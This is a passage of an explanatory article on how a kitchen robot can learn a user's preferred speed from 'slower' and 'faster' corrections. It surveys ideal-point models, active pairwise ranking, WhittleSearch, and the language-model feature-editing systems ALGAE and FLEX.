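This is highest at 0.3 metres per second. Like the first user, she says "slower" at 0.5 and "faster" at 0.2, but she has no ideal speed. If the travel time stayed the same, she would always prefer a slower trip.

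The robot can learn her weights without a squared feature if it accounts for both effects of a speed change. At 0.2 m/s, speeding up shortens the trip at a rate of 90 seconds per metre per second, so "faster" has the direction (1, −90), with travel time as the second feature. Her weights give w*·d = −1 + 2.25 = 1.25. "Slower" at 0.5 m/s has the direction (−1, 14.4), which gives w*·d = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Both values are positive, so the two remarks are consistent with her linear reward. They contradict each other only if the robot treats them as remarks about speed alone.

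The robot can tell the two users apart by changing the length of the path. On a path four times as long, the second user's favourite speed doubles to 0.6, because going slowly now adds more time to the trip. The first user's favourite is still 0.3. If the robot drives this 14.4-metre path at 0.45, the first user says "slower" and the second says "faster".

The general test is to change the feature that might be offsetting this one and see whether the preferred level changes too. A robot that fitted a peak to the second user's remarks without this test would do well on short paths but go too slowly on long ones. If the preferred level doesn't change, the user may still be trading speed against something the robot doesn't measure, such as motor noise. This matters less, because a peak in speed will predict her remarks well as long as the noise depends on speed in the same way on every trip.

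### When the sign depends on the setting

Many people would want a robot to move slowly near them and quickly everywhere else. Suppose a third user says "slower" when the robot passes her at 0.5 metres per second and "faster" when it crosses an empty room at 0.6. Under a quadratic reward for speed, these remarks would imply a + b < 0 and a + 1.2b > 0, so b would be positive. The robot would conclude that she likes some speed between 0.5 and 0.6 least.

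If the robot crosses the empty room at 0.5 and she still says "faster", the mistake is easier to detect. A reward that depends only on speed cannot slope both up and down at the same speed, so either one of the remarks is wrong or something else differs between the two trips.

The designer can solve this by splitting the feature. Let n be 1 when a person is within 2 metres and 0 otherwise. The features s·n and s·(1 − n) then measure speed near people and speed elsewhere. "Slower" near a person makes the first weight negative and "faster" in the empty room makes the second positive, so the designer can again read each correction as the sign of a weight. If the user wants a particular speed near people, the designer can also add s²·n, though each extra feature adds another weight to learn.

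The three users need different repairs, and a robot can use the pattern of their remarks to choose between them.

| Pattern in the remarks | Likely explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Slower" at high speeds and "faster" at low ones, with the same turning point on long and short paths | Ideal point | Add the square of the speed |
| The same, but the turning point rises with path length | Trade-off with time | Add travel time |
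| Opposite remarks at the same speed in different settings | The sign depends on the setting | Split speed by setting |

Opposite remarks at the same speed in what seems to be the same setting are more likely to come from a misheard word, a change of mind or a difference in the setting that the robot hasn't detected.

### Searching for the ideal point

Research on recommender systems and psychology has produced methods for finding a user's ideal point directly. In the ideal-point model, every item is a point in feature space, the user's perfect item is another point, x, and the user prefers items closer to x. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, contrast this with models in which more of an attribute is always better or always worse. If a user prefers p to q, then ‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖², which simplifies to

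(p − q)·x > (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²)/2.

This constraint is also a half-space, but it limits the position of the ideal point rather than the weights. Its boundary perpendicularly bisects the segment between p and q.

The first kitchen user, who likes a speed of 0.3, prefers a trip at 0.2 to one at 0.5. That choice shows that her ideal point is below 0.35, while "slower" at 0.5 shows only that it is below 0.5. But the 0.35 limit holds only if the peak is symmetric. If each centimetre per second too fast is as bad as two too slow, the same choice shows only that her ideal point is below 0.4. The limit from "slower" holds for any reward with a single peak.

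Whether people's peaks are symmetric is an empirical question. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) compared five models of how people judge budgets that differ from their ideal. It asked people for their ideal budget, then had them choose between pairs of budgets that missed it. If the ideal split is 40, 30 and 30, then 55, 35 and 10 is closer to it than 20, 15 and 65 by total difference (40 against 70). But the first split gives one category only a third of its ideal amount, while the second gives every category at least half. People who mind shortfalls more than excesses could reasonably prefer the second. A study of budgets can't establish how people judge a robot's speed, but it is a reason not to assume symmetry.

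The number of questions a robot needs depends heavily on how it chooses them. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied how to rank n items by their distance from an unknown ideal point in d dimensions. Their algorithm asks about a pair only if the answer can't be worked out from earlier ones, and the average number of questions it needs grows like d log n. A robot that chose pairs at random would have to ask about almost all of them. For example, 100 trips form 4,950 pairs. If the trips are described by two features, the paper's counting formula gives about 12 million possible rankings, so any method needs at least 24 yes-or-no answers to identify an arbitrary one.

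Jamieson and Nowak compare this to an eye test, in which a doctor finds one lens prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. They also point out that their model includes linear rewards. If the ideal point is extremely far away, moving towards it looks like moving in a fixed direction, as with a linear reward, and "faster" is always the right correction.

Massimino and Davenport asked how precisely comparisons can locate the ideal point itself. With randomly drawn items, the number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about twice as many comparisons. Trying the middle of the remaining interval, as the kitchen robot did, halves the error with only one more remark, but this search works for only one feature at a time.

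The spread of the items also matters. If they are all close together, nearly all the boundaries pass near the centre of the space, and we can't tell from the answers how far the ideal point is from the centre. For example, if a robot only moves at 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, a user who likes 0.3 and one who likes 0.8 will both say "faster" every time. If the items are too spread out, many boundaries miss the region where the ideal point could be. Massimino and Davenport found that adjusting the centre and spread of the items as the answers come in substantially reduces the number of comparisons needed.

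They also allowed for wrong answers by looking for a point that contradicts only a small fraction of the answers. The resulting error is at most proportional to the fraction of wrong answers, plus a term that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

### "More formal than this"

Image search offers a closer parallel to spoken corrections. Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman (2012), in *WhittleSearch*, built a system that lets a shopper look at a picture of a shoe and ask for something more formal. The shopper probably doesn't want the most formal shoe available, so the system treats the pictured shoe's formality as a lower bound. If the shopper later asks for something less formal than another shoe, that shoe sets an upper bound.

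The system needs an estimate of how formal each shoe is. Kovashka and colleagues showed each pair of images to five annotators, asked which image had more of an attribute, and kept the pairs on which most annotators agreed. They used these pairs to train one scoring function per attribute. Comparing two images is easier than giving an absolute score, and it avoids differences in how people calibrate their scores.

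The system ranks images by how many of the user's remarks each one satisfies. Images that satisfy all of them come first, followed by those that fail one, so a single mistaken remark moves the right shoe down the list without removing it. According to the abstract, this method found the target faster and more accurately than asking users to mark whole images as relevant or irrelevant.

A kitchen robot could store speed limits in the same way. If the user said "slower" at 0.5 and "faster" at 0.2, the speeds in between would satisfy both remarks, with no contradiction and no squared feature. But the count gives every remark the same importance, and all speeds inside the interval score the same. If no trip has both the right speed and the right distance from the table, the robot needs weights to tell which limit the user would rather relax.

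The system can also choose which image to ask about. In *Attribute Pivots for Guiding Relevance Feedback in Image Search*, Kovashka and Grauman (2013) had the system select "pivot" images and ask, for example, whether the target is more or less crowded than the pivot. It picks the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty most, much as the kitchen robot does by trying the middle of the interval.

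### Changing the list of features

If the ideal level is already known, the robot can use the distance from that level as a feature and keep a linear reward. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot that waters plants. Its system, ALGAE, compares a person's demonstration with the robot's own attempt and uses a language model to identify the missing feature. For watering, that feature was the vertical distance between the robot's hand and the height at which the person poured.

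A comparative such as "higher" has no fixed sign here, as with QuickLAP's speed feature. If a user says "higher" when the hand is already at the stored height, the remark is evidence that this height is wrong, and changing the weight wouldn't help.

ALGAE can only add features, but FLEX, the feature-editing system described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can also make them more general or remove them. Suppose a user who has asked a robot arm for coffee says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX first uses a language model, GPT-4o, to check whether the existing features cover the remark. If they don't, the model proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to measure it. The model then infers the purpose of the remark and may widen the feature to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that don't matter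 for the task. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations.

The researchers first tested whether all three operations were necessary, using a simulated robot that had to cross a grid without approaching hazards such as a hot stove. Seven scenarios covered every combination of the operations. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best), FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE scored 1.00 when the robot only had to add a feature but 0.59 when it had to generalise one. A method that started from a long list and only removed features scored between 0.43 and 1.00, and asking the language model once for a complete new list scored between 0.64 and 0.99.

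In 105 separate trials of each operation, the language model made the wrong edit 8.6 per cent of the time when adding features, 5.7 per cent when generalising and 3.8 per cent when removing.

A second simulation used sequences of five corrections to a robot arm. In one stage, a phone lay so close to the laptop that avoiding the laptop also kept the coffee away from the phone. The user saw nothing wrong, although the robot had no feature for phones. The problem became visible only in the next stage, after the researchers had removed the laptop. Similarly, a robot tested only on short paths in the kitchen may seem to have learned the right speed, so the user's correction can come too late.

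The researchers then recruited 12 people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the removal-only method, each on a different task: carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. In each task, they watched a simulated arm and typed five corrections to bring its motion closer to a goal the researchers had set.

Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Its advantage over the removal-only method was significant only for understanding (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences weren't significant. In a separate offline test that combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations experts had recorded on a real arm, FLEX again learned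 the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

FLEX uses a correction to determine which features matter, but not how much. The researchers acknowledge that "Stay even further away from the laptop" therefore has no effect on the weights. If the robot already has a feature for distance to the laptop, the user has to give another demonstration to get the robot to move farther away.

The example code that the researchers gave the language model shows how a feature can include a limit. For the grid, the distance to an object stops counting beyond 3 units, so a robot already that far away gains nothing by going farther. This limit expresses "far enough" but doesn't penalize going too far, because the reward levels off instead of falling.

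The arm example uses another feature with a misleading name, "distance_to_book", which is zero beyond a margin of 0.4 and rises as the arm gets closer to the book. FLEX can handle this because it learns the sign of the weight from demonstrations.

The tests did not include speed, any feature with an ideal level, or any feature whose sign depended on the setting. In principle, a language model could respond to "slower when you're near me" by adding a feature for speed near people. But the researchers note that FLEX works best for widely shared preferences and struggles with personal ones. Most people would want coffee kept away from a laptop, but a language model has little basis for predicting that a particular person prefers a speed of 0.3 metres per second.
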